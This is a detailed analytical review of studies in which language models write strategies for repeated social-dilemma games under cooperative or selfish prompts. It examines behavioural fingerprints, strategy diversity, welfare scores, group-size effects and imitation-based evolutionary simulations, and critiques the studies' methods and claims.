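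For collective strategies the researchers used the words "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial", and for selfish ones "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" and "selfish". For each word, they measured the separation between its programs and those of the opposite attitude. The averages over the eight words are:

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
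| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

For all three models, the separation between attitudes was lowest in the common pool game. This may be partly because even a selfish player loses out if the stock collapses early. GPT-5.4 Mini had the highest separation in that game and in the collective risk game, which could come from a larger gap between the attitudes or from more uniform sets.

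### When "collective" is closer to selfish

If the words for an attitude are interchangeable, programs written for one of them should resemble those written for the other three more than those written for the opposite attitude. Willis and colleagues tested this by comparing each word's programs with both groups. Across eight words, three models and three games, the programs were closer to their own attitude in 69 of 72 cases. The three exceptions all involve the word "collective" in the common pool game:

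| Programs written for "collective" | Separation from the other three collective words | Separation from the selfish words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, public goods | 0.82 | 1.66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, common pool | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, public goods | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, common pool | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, public goods | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, common pool | 0.88 | 0.83 |

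GPT's common pool result and Gemini's public goods result are nearly ties, but the direction is consistent. Of the four cooperative words, "collective" produced the programs closest to the selfish set for every model and game. "Altruistic" produced the most distant programs in seven of the nine cases, and "benevolent" did in the other two.

One possible explanation is that "altruistic" implies giving something up, while "collective" only specifies whose outcome matters. A program that serves the group might punish free-riders, and so defect more often than an altruistic one. The distances alone can't confirm this, because they show that two sets differ but not how.

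The result affects how to interpret any study that relies on a single word in its prompts. If a model's "collective" programs are less cooperative than expected, the same model might have written different ones when prompted with "altruistic". Using several synonyms reduces the dependence on one word, but it also adds to the spread within a set of programs. A higher mean pairwise distance could therefore reflect variety in the prompts as well as in the model's strategies.

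### Six models in the first version

The first version of the study, from February 2026, used the single words "collective" and "exploitative". It covered six models, of which only Claude Haiku 4.5 is also in the revised version. The fingerprint came from a five-round game with 50 runs per history, and players could see what each opponent had done instead of only a count. This makes more histories possible in each round. Before the third round, for instance, there are 20 histories instead of 16, because it matters whether the same opponent cooperated twice or two opponents cooperated once each. The total is:

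1 + 4 + 20 + 120 + 816 = 961

The last round accounts for 85% of these entries, compared with 75% in the revised version. Since the game length, the attitude words and most of the models also changed, scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Within the first version, the results for the public goods game were:

| | Distance, collective | Distance, exploitative | Separation | Participation ratio, collective | Participation ratio, exploitative |
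|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT 5 Mini | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Mistral 7b | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Claude's exploitative programs were by far the most alike, with a distance of 0.2. Willis and colleagues conclude that Claude uses one narrow template of near-constant defection when prompted to exploit others, while its cooperative strategies vary widely. Its exploitative programs were much less alike in the collective risk game, where the distance was 0.5, and in the common pool game, where it was 1.0.

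The weight of the last round could explain part of the low score. If every program in a set defects in the last round, 816 of the 961 entries are identical, and the set can't score above about 0.67 however much its programs differ in the first four rounds. Such programs would score only 0.39 if their cooperation rates in the first four rounds were random. Claude's 0.2 is well below that, so its programs probably were similar in the earlier rounds too, but the similarity is less striking than it looks on a scale that runs to 1.73.

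Mistral's programs had a mean distance of 1.5 for both attitudes, among the highest in the study, and a separation of only 0.1. The programs varied a great deal, but the requested attitude had almost no influence on the variation. With participation ratios of about 2, the sets look much like the example with two either-or choices. This may be partly because the researchers removed plans that Mistral couldn't turn into working code. A weak model can score high on distance by writing a few simple programs that contradict each other.

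GPT 5 Mini shows the reverse, with moderate distances and participation ratios above 6. Willis and colleagues say that its behaviour varied in many independent ways that had little to do with the prompt. Which model is more diverse depends on whether diversity means large differences or many kinds of difference. The attitude explained little of the diversity in either model.

The common pool game again separated the attitudes least. The highest separation there was 0.6, for Claude, compared with 1.6 in each of the other games. The synonym test suggests that the word "collective" may have contributed to the low separation, although the researchers ran that test later and mostly with other models.

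### A reworded prompt

Willis and colleagues also checked whether the results depend on how the prompt describes the game. They adapted a public goods prompt from a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues. They removed the parts about institutions, rewards and punishments, and replaced variable contributions with a choice between contributing everything and contributing nothing. They kept the attitude, the rules and the coding procedure the same. Each model wrote 128 strategies with the new prompt.

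In the two-dimensional plot, DeepSeek R1's programs moved the most, followed by Llama's. For the other four models, the old and new programs largely overlapped. The researchers judged this mostly by eye, and the plot leaves out a quarter of the variance. They could have calculated the separation between old and new programs, as they later did for the synonyms, to show whether the change of prompt mattered as much as a change of attitude.

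They do report the mean distances within some of the new collective sets, but without dividing them as usual. Dividing them by 12.7, the divisor for 961 entries, gives about 1.4 for Claude, 1.5 for Llama and Mistral, and 0.4 for Gemini. These are close to the values for the original prompt, so the spread seems fairly stable. But a set can keep the same spread while all its programs shift in one direction, so a stable distance doesn't rule out a change in behaviour.

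### Fingerprints based on a probe

Researchers compared game-playing programs by their behaviour long before language models wrote any. *The Parametrized Probabilistic Finite State Transducer Probe Game Player Fingerprint Model* (Tsang, 2010) defines a player by the probability of its moves in response to every possible sequence of opponent moves, regardless of how the program is written. The exhaustive test applies the same idea to a short game.

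Longer games need a cheaper method. The Ashlock fingerprint, which the Axelrod library's documentation explains in Axelrod's *Fingerprinting*, tests a strategy against a single known strategy, the probe. The probe cooperates with probability x, defects with probability y, and otherwise plays as usual. The strategy's average score for each combination of x and y forms a map. With tit for tat as the probe and x + y below 1, the scores per round in a long match are:

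always cooperate: 3(1 − y)

always defect: 1 + 4x

A strategy that always cooperates scores lower as the probe defects more often, while one that always defects scores higher as the probe cooperates more often, so their maps look very different. But an average of 3 points per round can come either from mutual cooperation or from always defecting against an opponent who cooperates half the time. Tsang notes that fingerprints based on scores can fail to distinguish very different strategies, and that they work only for two players who move at the same time.

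Tsang's alternative replaces the score with how often each combination of moves occurs, and it gives each match length an explicit weight. But a probe that responds only to the latest move still can't distinguish every pair of strategies. Tsang proves that two strategies get the same fingerprint exactly when they give the same total probability to each group of histories that such a probe treats alike. Histories in the same group contain the same combinations of moves in a different order, so the fingerprint misses some differences in timing.

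The exhaustive fingerprint keeps these differences because every history has its own entry. But it counts each history once, which implicitly gives the last round 4,096 times the weight of the first. A longer test would increase this imbalance. Researchers could instead give each round the same total weight without rerunning any program.

The Axelrod library also offers a simpler record, the transitive fingerprint, which shows how often a strategy cooperates in each round against a range of opponents. By default, the opponents are 50 random players with increasing probabilities of cooperation. Against a player who cooperates 30% of the time, tit for tat cooperates 30% of the time from the second round on. A program that copies the opponent's move from two rounds earlier does the same from the third round on, so the two transitive fingerprints look almost the same. But the two programs would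 make opposite moves in nearly every round against an opponent who alternates between cooperation and defection.

### Why counting programs is not enough

Counting the different programs or descriptions in a set, the easiest measure of diversity, can overstate how much their behaviour varies, because two programs can behave identically but have different code or contain rules that never apply. For example, deleting the unused 40% rule from Claude's altruistic program would change its text but not its behaviour in a group of four.

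Experts can miss such duplicates even in a well-documented collection. Glynatsi and Knight found that EasyGo and Fool Me Forever, which ranked next to each other among the 15 best in tournaments whose matches could end after any round, were the same strategy. Both defect until the opponent defects, and cooperate from then on. Slow Tit For Two Tats and Tit For 2 Tats, which both ranked near the top in noisy tournaments, were also identical, and the library's developers later removed Slow Tit For Two Tats.

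Comparing fingerprints would find such duplicates automatically, at least within the length of the test. Researchers could then report how many distinct fingerprints a set contains, which would be two for the set of unconditional cooperators and defectors. For programs that choose randomly, they would have to decide how large a difference to attribute to sampling error. They would also have to decide whether a program counts as new if it differs from another only after a history that rarely occurs.

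## Groups that mix cooperative and selfish strategies

Willis and colleagues also ran the programs together in groups to see how they behave in actual play. Developers could use this test before releasing a model. The paper argues that, at a minimum, groups with a majority of collective strategies should do well, and that ideally welfare should decline gradually as the share of selfish strategies grows.

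For each game, Willis and colleagues formed a group by drawing a chosen number of collective and selfish strategies from one model's two sets of 512, without using any program twice. The group played 20 rounds, and the researchers recorded its total payoff. They repeated this 200 times for each mix, with groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. A group of 4 allows five mixes, from entirely selfish to entirely collective, while a group of 256 allows 257.

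With 200 repetitions, random variation in the draw has little effect on the averages. Even if half the groups with a given mix succeeded completely and the other half failed completely, the standard error would be only about 0.035. But the average alone could not distinguish that case from one in which every group scored 0.5.

### Working out the scale

The score is welfare efficiency, the group's total payoff rescaled from the lowest possible total (0) to the highest (1).

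In the public goods game, a group of n players with c cooperators earns n + c per round. The lowest total is n, when everyone defects, and the highest is 2n, when everyone cooperates. Welfare efficiency is therefore c/n, the share of moves that are cooperative.

Scores in the collective risk game are less intuitive. The total is lowest when the group falls one contribution short of the threshold, because all its contributions are wasted, so universal defection scores above 0. With four players, universal defection earns a total of 4. The minimum is 3 and the maximum is 10, so it scores 1/7, or 0.14. With 64 players it scores 0.24. Universal cooperation scores only 0.71 with four players and 0.75 with 64, because half the contributions are unnecessary.

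In the common pool game, a group earns the most, 42 units each, by cooperating for 19 rounds and emptying the stock in the last. It earns the least, 4 each, if everyone defects in the first round. Cooperating in all 20 rounds earns 40 each, which scores 36/38, or 0.95, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

The table gives the scores of four-player groups in which a fixed number of players always cooperate and the rest always defect.

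| Players who always cooperate | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

So a score of 0.14 can mean that everyone defected in the collective risk game, or that half the players cooperated in the common pool game. The common pool scores jump when the number of cooperators rises from two to three because the stock can sustain itself only if more than two thirds of the players cooperate. If the share stays at or below that, regrowth can't keep up with the harvest, and the stock shrinks towards zero whatever the group's size.

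### Results for the three newer models

In the public goods game, welfare collapsed in groups of strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini when collective strategies made up only about 40% of the group. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's groups were the most robust, which Willis and colleagues attribute largely to the fact that its selfish strategies often open with cooperation.

The published code of GPT's typical programs shows how cooperation can collapse. The collective program cooperates as long as at least half the group cooperated in the previous round. The selfish program defects in the first two rounds, then cooperates if at least half its opponents have been cooperating, and defects again in the last round. In a group of 64 with 32 copies of each, exactly half the players cooperate in the first round, so the collective programs keep cooperating and the selfish ones join them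 from round 3 to round 19. The group scores 0.93. If a selfish program replaces one of the collective ones, only 31 players cooperate in the first round. Everyone then defects for the rest of the game, and the group scores 0.02.

The real sets contain many different programs, so their threshold may not be exactly half. The example also shows why opening moves matter. With 40% collective programs of this kind, cooperation ends after one round if every selfish program opens with defection. If a quarter of the selfish programs open with cooperation, 55% of the group cooperates in the first round, and the collective programs keep cooperating.

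In the collective risk game, groups with many collective strategies reached the threshold, but more players contributed than necessary. Adding some selfish players can therefore raise welfare. A group of 64 scores 0.75 if everyone contributes, 0.87 if 16 players defect, and 1 if 32 defect, but 0 if 33 defect. Since even the ideal number of contributors leaves no margin for error, a gradual decline in welfare is an unsuitable standard for this game. With a selfish majority, groups of 64 never reached the threshold, and the three models scored about the same.

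In the common pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in small groups, even when most of the strategies were selfish, but failed in large groups. So no single ranking of the models holds across games and group sizes.

### Total welfare and exploitation

Welfare efficiency adds up everyone's payoffs, so it doesn't show who gained at whose expense. In a four-player public goods game lasting 20 rounds, a group with two players who always cooperate and two who always defect scores 0.5. The cooperators earn 20 each, and the defectors earn 40 each. A group whose four players all cooperate in the same ten rounds and defect in the other ten also scores 0.5, but each player earns 30.

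Exploitation can also occur in groups with high scores. In the GPT example with 32 copies of each program, the selfish programs earn 40 each, as much as they would in a fully cooperative group, while the collective ones earn 37. Payoffs can be much less equal in the common pool game. One constant defector among three constant cooperators earns 46 units, more than the 40 it would have earned if all four had cooperated. The others earn 23 each, although the group still scores 0.65.

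A test that gives higher scores when welfare declines gradually can favour exploitable strategies. If collective programs cooperate unconditionally and selfish ones always defect, welfare in the public goods game falls in a straight line as the share of selfish programs grows. With 25 cooperators in a group of 64, the group's score is 0.39. But each cooperator earns 0.78 per round, less than the 1 it would earn if everyone defected, while each defector earns 1.78. Conditional programs like GPT's would stop cooperating after the first round, which lowers the group's score to 0.02 but limits how much their own users lose.

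Because the same model writes both the collective and the selfish strategies, it can score well by writing resilient collective strategies or by writing selfish ones that do little harm. Gemini's result fits the second explanation better, because its selfish strategies were unusually cooperative. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing each model's collective strategies against the same defectors. They could also report the average payoff for each attitude, which the simulations already produce. Those payoffs also determine which strategies would spread if users imitated successful peers.

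### The first version of the study

Among the six models in the February version, DeepSeek R1 stood out for its robustness as the share of exploitative strategies grew. Here too, the exploitative strategies may partly explain the result. Their fingerprints were not very far from those of DeepSeek's collective strategies and varied widely, so a random draw probably included some fairly cooperative programs.

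GPT 5 Mini wrote schedules in which players take turns to cooperate. These failed because the players have to agree on who goes first, and the programs had no way to communicate. Turn-taking makes sense in a game like collective risk, where only half the players should contribute in each round. But if every program contributes in odd rounds and defects in even ones, a group of four alternates between scores of 0.71 and 0.14, for an average of 0.43. If each program picks its starting round by coin toss, the expected score is 0.64, well short of 1. The model also ignored the prompt's instruction not to rely on "cooperation schedules".

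In the common pool game, only Claude's collective strategies achieved the best possible outcomes at every group size. Willis and colleagues took this to suggest that complex games require highly capable reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. They also found that these models write the most effective exploitative strategies.

The researchers repeated the public goods test with a multiplier of 3 instead of 2 and got very similar results. This suggests the findings don't depend on the exact reward for cooperation, at least within that range.

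### Whether newer models do worse

The first version has weak evidence for its claim that newer models lead to worse outcomes than older ones. It compares recent models, most of them built for reasoning, with two much older open models, Llama 3.1 70b and Mistral 7b. These two also differ from the recent models in developer, size and training, and the study includes no earlier model from the same series as any of the recent ones.

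The older models may also have done better because they followed the prompt poorly. Mistral's programs barely differed between the two attitudes, so a group of its "exploitative" strategies should achieve about the same welfare as a group of its collective ones. A newer model that follows an instruction to write exploitative strategies will produce worse outcomes, even if it has no greater tendency to exploit others without that instruction.

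DeepSeek R1 also counts against the claim, because it was one of the recent reasoning models but was robust. The revised version's abstract omits the claim, and that version can't test it because it covers only recent models.

Other research is mixed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. Willis and colleagues had adapted their check on wording from this paper's prompt. If the finding is right, the relevant difference between models may be whether they reason, not how old they are. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared successive models from the same developers. The models chose each move themselves, and the cooperation rates below are for the prisoner's dilemma.

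| | Earliest | Middle | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini) | 50.3% | 38.5% | 6.3% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash) | 8.3% | 28.5% | 56.8% |

Cooperation fell in OpenAI's series and rose in Google's, so there is no general trend towards less cooperation. OpenAI's decline didn't continue either, since the later and larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. These models received no instruction to be selfish, and most of the written-strategy results concern groups, so the figures don't directly refute the claim. But they show that comparing unrelated models can't establish an effect of age, because choosing different developers could reverse the result.

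### Group size and the private return

Larger groups often did worse in these tests, as Gemini's did in the common pool game. But group size also changes the incentives. In the public goods game, a player in a group of n players gets back only 2/n of each unit they contribute. The last column of the table shows the multiplier that would keep this private return at 0.5.

| Players | Private return with a multiplier of 2 | Multiplier for a private return of 0.5 |
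|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 8 |
| 64 | 0.031 | 32 |
| 256 | 0.008 | 128 |

Shank, Kashima and colleagues (*Dilemma of Dilemmas*, 2015) point out that researchers can hold either the multiplier or the private return constant as a group grows, but not both. They compared the two approaches with 390 people in groups of two or five. People cooperated less in the larger groups when the multiplier was constant. When the private return was constant, they cooperated more in the larger groups at a return of 0.6 and about equally in both group sizes at 0.8.

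*Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) describes a similar experiment with a private return of 0.5, in which groups of 40 contributed more than groups of 4. In a many-player prisoner's dilemma, cooperation instead fell as groups grew. *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* explains the difference by what each player earns when everyone cooperates. People cooperate more in larger groups if this amount grows with group size, and less if it stays the same. Willis and colleagues used the second arrangement, in which each player earns 2 when everyone cooperates, whatever the group size.

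The private incentive to cooperate also weakens as groups grow in the other two games. In the collective risk game, if every other player has a 50% chance of contributing, one player's contribution decides the outcome 38% of the time in a group of 4 but only 10% of the time in a group of 64. In the common pool game, a single defection from a full stock gains the defector 2 units at any group size. That defection lowers what each cooperator can harvest in the next round by 0.31 units in a group of 4 and by 0.016 units in a group of 64.

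A written strategy reacts to incentives only if its code contains a rule for them. None of the six typical programs for the public goods game becomes less cooperative because its private return has fallen. Claude's selfish program even becomes more cooperative. If all its opponents cooperated in the previous round, it cooperates half the time in a group of 4 and 97% of the time in a group of 64. If 40% of a group of 64 used Claude's collective program and 60% used its selfish one, cooperation would rise to more than 80% of moves by round 10. Claude's real groups collapsed at about that mix, so other programs in its sets must have caused the collapse.

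Group size can matter even if neither the incentives nor the programs' behaviour changes. Suppose each player in the collective risk game contributes with a fixed probability:

| Probability that each player contributes | Group of 4 reaches the threshold | Group of 64 reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 7% |
| 60% | 82% | 96% |

A small group can succeed by luck, but a large one behaves much like the average of the set it is drawn from. Larger groups are therefore more likely to fail if the average is below the threshold, and more likely to succeed if it is above. This could partly explain Gemini's failure in the common pool game, where more than two thirds of the players need to cooperate. If 60% of the programs in a set always cooperate and the rest always defect, a random group of 4 has enough cooperators 48% of the time, but a group of 256 only about 2% of the time.

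Other studies of language models examine the effect of group size separately. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) varies the private return and group size in separate tests, although its groups have at most eight members. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, found that behaviour in a coordination task can change qualitatively as a group grows, and they recommend testing a range of sizes.

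A direct test would be easy because Willis and colleagues' programs take the multiplier as an input. The researchers could rerun the groups of 64 with a multiplier of 32, which restores the private return of 0.5, without having a model write new programs. Welfare efficiency would still equal the share of cooperative moves, so the scores would be comparable. GPT's typical programs don't use the multiplier, so they would play exactly as before. Gemini's typical collective program would cooperate after only 2 opponents had cooperated, instead of 32. Claude's typical selfish program would require 32 cooperating opponents, instead of 2, before it might cooperate.

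## Simulations in which successful strategies spread

A user who sees others earn more with a different kind of strategy may switch to it, and over time such switches change the mix of strategies in a population. Researchers simulate this to estimate which attitudes would spread. Simulated users copy an attitude, not a program, and the simulation then draws a program at random from the set for that attitude. Selection therefore favours the attitude whose programs do best on average and can't single out the best program in a set. Willis and colleagues chose this design to model the typical behaviour that a prompt elicits.

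### The Moran process

For the prisoner's dilemma they used a Moran process, a model that comes from genetics, with 12 players:

1. Each player starts with an attitude. In a balanced population, four players are aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral.
2. Every player plays a 1,000-round match against every other. A player's fitness is its total payoff.
3. The simulation picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to fitness.
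4. The copy replaces a player picked at random, with equal chances for all 12.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until all players have the same attitude. An attitude that dies out can't return.

The head-to-head payoffs of GPT-4o's strategies under the default prompt show what happens in the first step. An aggressive player meets three aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral players, so its fitness, in points per round added up over 11 matches, is

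3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26 = 22.83

A cooperative player gets 27.16 and a neutral one 27.13. The chance that the copied player is aggressive is therefore 29.6%, compared with 33.3% if payoffs didn't matter. The number of aggressive players rises if the copy is aggressive and the player it replaces is not, with a probability of 0.296 × 2/3, or 19.7%. It falls if the reverse happens, with a probability of 0.704 × 1/3, or 23.5%. The bias in each step is small, but it adds up over the many steps of a run.

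Without selection, each of the 12 players is equally likely to have its copies eventually fill the population. An attitude's chance of taking over would then equal its initial share of the population, which is 33% from a balanced start. If an attitude takes over more often than that, selection favours it.

### Results for two players

The 2025 study ran 100 simulations for each combination of model and prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran 500 for each in a May study and again in an August study of four Chinese models. All three studies also started some runs with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, averaged over all models and prompts, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

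| | Equal shares | Equal shares, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without selection | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 2025, two models | 13% (4–19) | 23% (15–37) | 46% (35–66) | 57% (41–63) |
| May 2026, four models | 13% (2–27) | 29% (14–40) | 42% (12–65) | 65% (52–77) |
| August 2026, four models | 13% (1–23) | 35% (25–44) | 42% (17–70) | 68% (55–80) |

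When the simulations had no noise and started from equal shares, aggression did worse than chance in all 30 combinations. Cooperative and neutral strategies shared most of the remaining wins. In the May study, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of 12 combinations, but this count is not very informative because cooperative and neutral programs usually behave almost alike. The August paper compares its own count of 6 with the 9 reported in the first version of the May study, a figure Zúñiga Bolívar had since corrected to 10.

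Noise raised the share of aggressive wins in all 12 combinations of the May study, and in three of them the share exceeded 33%. The highest was 40%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prose prompt. The other two were 36%, which 500 runs can't reliably distinguish from 33%. In August, the share exceeded 33% in seven of 12 combinations. But for both starting points, the average shares under noise are close to the initial shares. Noise mostly seems to have removed aggression's disadvantage, as one would expect if it narrows the payoff gap between attitudes, and it gave aggression a clear advantage in only a few cases.

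When simulations started with an aggressive majority and had no noise, aggression won less often than its initial share in every combination except GLM-5.1 with the prose prompt. The May results ranged from 12% for Claude 4.6 with the default prompt to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prose prompt. With noise, three of the 12 May results exceeded 67%, with 77% and 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper's text mentions only the two Gemini 2.5 Flash results.

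GPT-4o with the default prompt was the weakest case in 2025, because aggression won 66% of the runs that started with an aggressive majority. Its payoffs explain this result. With eight aggressive players, an aggressive or neutral player's fitness is 21.37 and a cooperative player's is 21.38, so selection initially favours no attitude. Aggression becomes the better choice if the number of aggressive players rises, and cooperation does if it falls. Willis and colleagues call this aggressive attitude evolutionarily stable, which means that a few players with another attitude can't spread in a population where everyone else has it.

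Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider correlates most strongly with the outcome, but the choice of prompt mattered about as much. When runs began with an aggressive majority and had no noise, Claude 4.6's aggressive strategies won 12% of them with the default prompt, 32% with the prose prompt and 59% after self-critique. With the default prompt, the four models differed by only 24 percentage points.

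In simulations that started from equal shares, self-critique made aggressive strategies win more often for all ten models in the three studies. They won more often partly because they had become less aggressive, and their takeovers do less harm. Two of Claude 4.6's aggressive strategies earn 1.00 per round against each other under the default prompt and 2.43 after self-critique. The share of aggressive takeovers is therefore a poor measure of risk unless researchers also report what players earn afterwards.

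### Why 500 runs are not enough

A share estimated from 100 runs has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, compared with at most 2.2 for 500 runs. With 100 runs, noise seemed to help Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperative strategies, but the effect disappeared with 500.

As with repeated tournaments, more runs don't show how another set of programs from the same model would do. The head-to-head payoffs almost determine the result. If neutral strategies earn the same as cooperative ones, the chance that aggression takes over from i aggressive players is

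(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂…γᵢ₋₁) / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂…γ₁₁)

where γₖ is the fitness of a non-aggressive player divided by that of an aggressive one when k of the 12 players are aggressive. If payoffs made no difference, every γ would be 1 and the formula would give i/12, the initial share. With the published payoffs for the default prompt it gives:

| | From 4 aggressive, calculated | From 4, simulated | From 8 aggressive, calculated | From 8, simulated |
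|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (100 runs) | 21% | 14% | 61% | 66% |
| Claude 4.6 (500 runs) | 2% | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (500 runs) | 1% | 2% | 20% | 22% |

Where the simulation had 500 runs, its result is within two points of the calculation. A million runs would bring the two closer but would not correct any error in the payoffs.

That error comes from having only 25 strategies per attitude. Suppose a fifth of the programs a model writes when asked for aggression are fairly cooperative. A set of 25 would contain five of these on average, but sets with three or seven would be common. Each set would have different payoffs and a different chance of takeover. A researcher would need 100 strategies per attitude to halve this variation.

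Zúñiga Bolívar limits the May conclusions to the sets tested, but the August paper attributes the differences between laboratories to the models. Its main evidence is a test in which aggression won 9% of runs with DeepSeek's strategies and 1% with Qwen's, a difference of almost six standard errors. The test treats the 500 runs as the sample, so it establishes a difference between the two sets of strategies, which is a weaker claim than a difference between the models. When another model rewrote the code for about a tenth of DeepSeek's programs, aggression's share of wins rose from 9% to 13%. Generating several sets per model would show how much of the difference between models is due to chance. Researchers could get a rough estimate from the existing programs by repeatedly drawing 25 at random from each set, allowing repeats, and recalculating the payoffs each time.

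### Imitation among 512 users

For group games, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each choose one of three models and one of two attitudes. The population starts evenly divided among the six possible combinations. In each generation, the simulation forms groups at random until every user has played four games. The groups have either 4 or 64 members.

Users then compare themselves with a randomly sampled peer and may copy that peer's choice. The probability of copying depends on the difference in payoff:

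probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff)))

The selection strength β sets how strongly payoffs affect whether users copy their peers. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and β = 1, a user has a 50% chance of copying a peer who earned the same, 73% if the peer earned the maximum and the user the minimum, and 27% in the reverse case. This preference for higher earners is weak, but its effect accumulates over the simulation's 2,000 generations. If every user makes one comparison per generation, a choice with a steady payoff lead of 0.1 grows from half the population to 99% in roughly 90 generations.

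Each inherited choice, which the researchers call a gene, also has a 0.25% chance of mutating. For each gene, this affects about one user in the population per generation. An attitude that has disappeared can therefore return, unlike in the Moran process.

Mutation can bias a simulation if it produces some strategies more often than others. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), by Vallinder and Hughes, has this weakness because in each generation the models write new strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that the changes Vallinder and Hughes observed could come from such a bias, and includes a control condition without selection to measure the bias. The imitation model draws on fixed sets of programs. If its mutations favour no option, then without selection each of the six choices would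 average 17% of the population and the collective attitude would average 50%.

After 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, welfare efficiency in groups of 4 was 65% in the public goods game, 57% in the collective risk game and 91% in the common pool game. In groups of 64, it was 4%, 23% and 15%, respectively. The 23% in the collective risk game is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 scores when everyone defects, so the few remaining contributions were wasted.

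### How sensitive the results are

Willis and colleagues repeated the simulation with other selection strengths, and with 16 games per generation instead of 4. The upper half of the table shows final welfare efficiency, and the lower half shows the share of users with a collective attitude.

| | Public goods, 4 | Collective risk, 4 | Common pool, 4 | Public goods, 64 | Collective risk, 64 | Common pool, 64 |
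|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, β = 0.25 | 71% | 67% | 83% | 19% | 26% | 24% |
| Welfare, β = 1 | 65% | 57% | 91% | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Welfare, β = 1, 16 games | 63% | 57% | 90% | 4% | 23% | 14% |
| Welfare, β = 4 | 49% | 56% | 94% | 1% | 24% | 8% |
| Collective users, β = 0.25 | 53% | 26% | 61% | 23% | 24% | 36% |
| Collective users, β = 1, 16 games | 40% | 19% | 54% | 10% | 9% | 20% |
| Collective users, β = 4 | 18% | 24% | 12% | 4% | 3% | 6% |

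Results in large groups are poor at every selection strength. Even with β = 0.25, where the chance of copying stays between 44% and 56%, selfish users make up about two thirds to three quarters of the population.

In small groups, the share of collective users doesn't predict welfare. With β = 4, only 12% of users in the common pool game have a collective attitude, but welfare is 94%, almost what permanent cooperation would achieve. This is because 87% of users have chosen Gemini's selfish strategies, which cooperate well in small groups. Stronger selection therefore increased both the share of selfish users and welfare.

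The researchers increased the number of games because a collective user who plays only four might by chance meet mostly other collective users. They found little change and concluded that the results are stable across different levels of mixing. But little change was almost certain with β = 1, because the probability of copying is then almost a straight-line function of the payoff difference. Averaging over more games therefore reduces chance variation without changing which choice spreads on average. The test would be more informative with β = 4, where a large payoff difference in a few games has a less than proportional effect on the probability of copying.

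### The February version and the revision

In the first version of the group study, from February 2026, Claude's exploitative strategies usually won. They won all 100 runs of the public goods game at both group sizes, 50 runs of the collective risk game at one group size and 100 at the other, and 98 runs of the common pool game with large groups. Only the common pool game with groups of 4 favoured collective strategies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's won 91 of those runs. The paper's illustration of a single run in that setting shows Claude's exploitative strategies winning, but the results table has no such win, so the illustration must come from a separate run or carry the wrong label.

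In the revision, GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies led in large groups in two of the three games, and Claude's led in the third, the common pool game. Claude's lead in that game depends on the settings. With 16 games per generation, Claude's selfish strategies had 36% of users and GPT's had 31%, but with β = 4, GPT's had 61% and Claude's had 29%.

So much changed between the versions that no single cause can account for the new winner:

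| | February version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six | Three, with only Claude Haiku 4.5 in both |
| Words for the attitudes | "Collective" and "exploitative" | Four synonyms each for collective and selfish |
| What players observe | Every opponent's moves | How many opponents cooperated |
| Copying | All but the 64 top earners copy someone, in proportion to payoff | Users compare themselves with one peer |
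| Mutation | 10% of those who copy | 0.25% per gene |
| End of a run | One choice reaches 75%, or 200 generations | 2,000 generations |
| Reported result | Most common choice in each run | Average final shares |

At the February mutation rate, about 45 of the 512 users were given a random choice in every generation. Roughly half of those choices would have been collective, so exploitative strategies always had cooperators to exploit. The rate also helps explain why no choice reached 75% of the population in small groups. A "win" in those groups means only that one choice was the most common after 200 generations.

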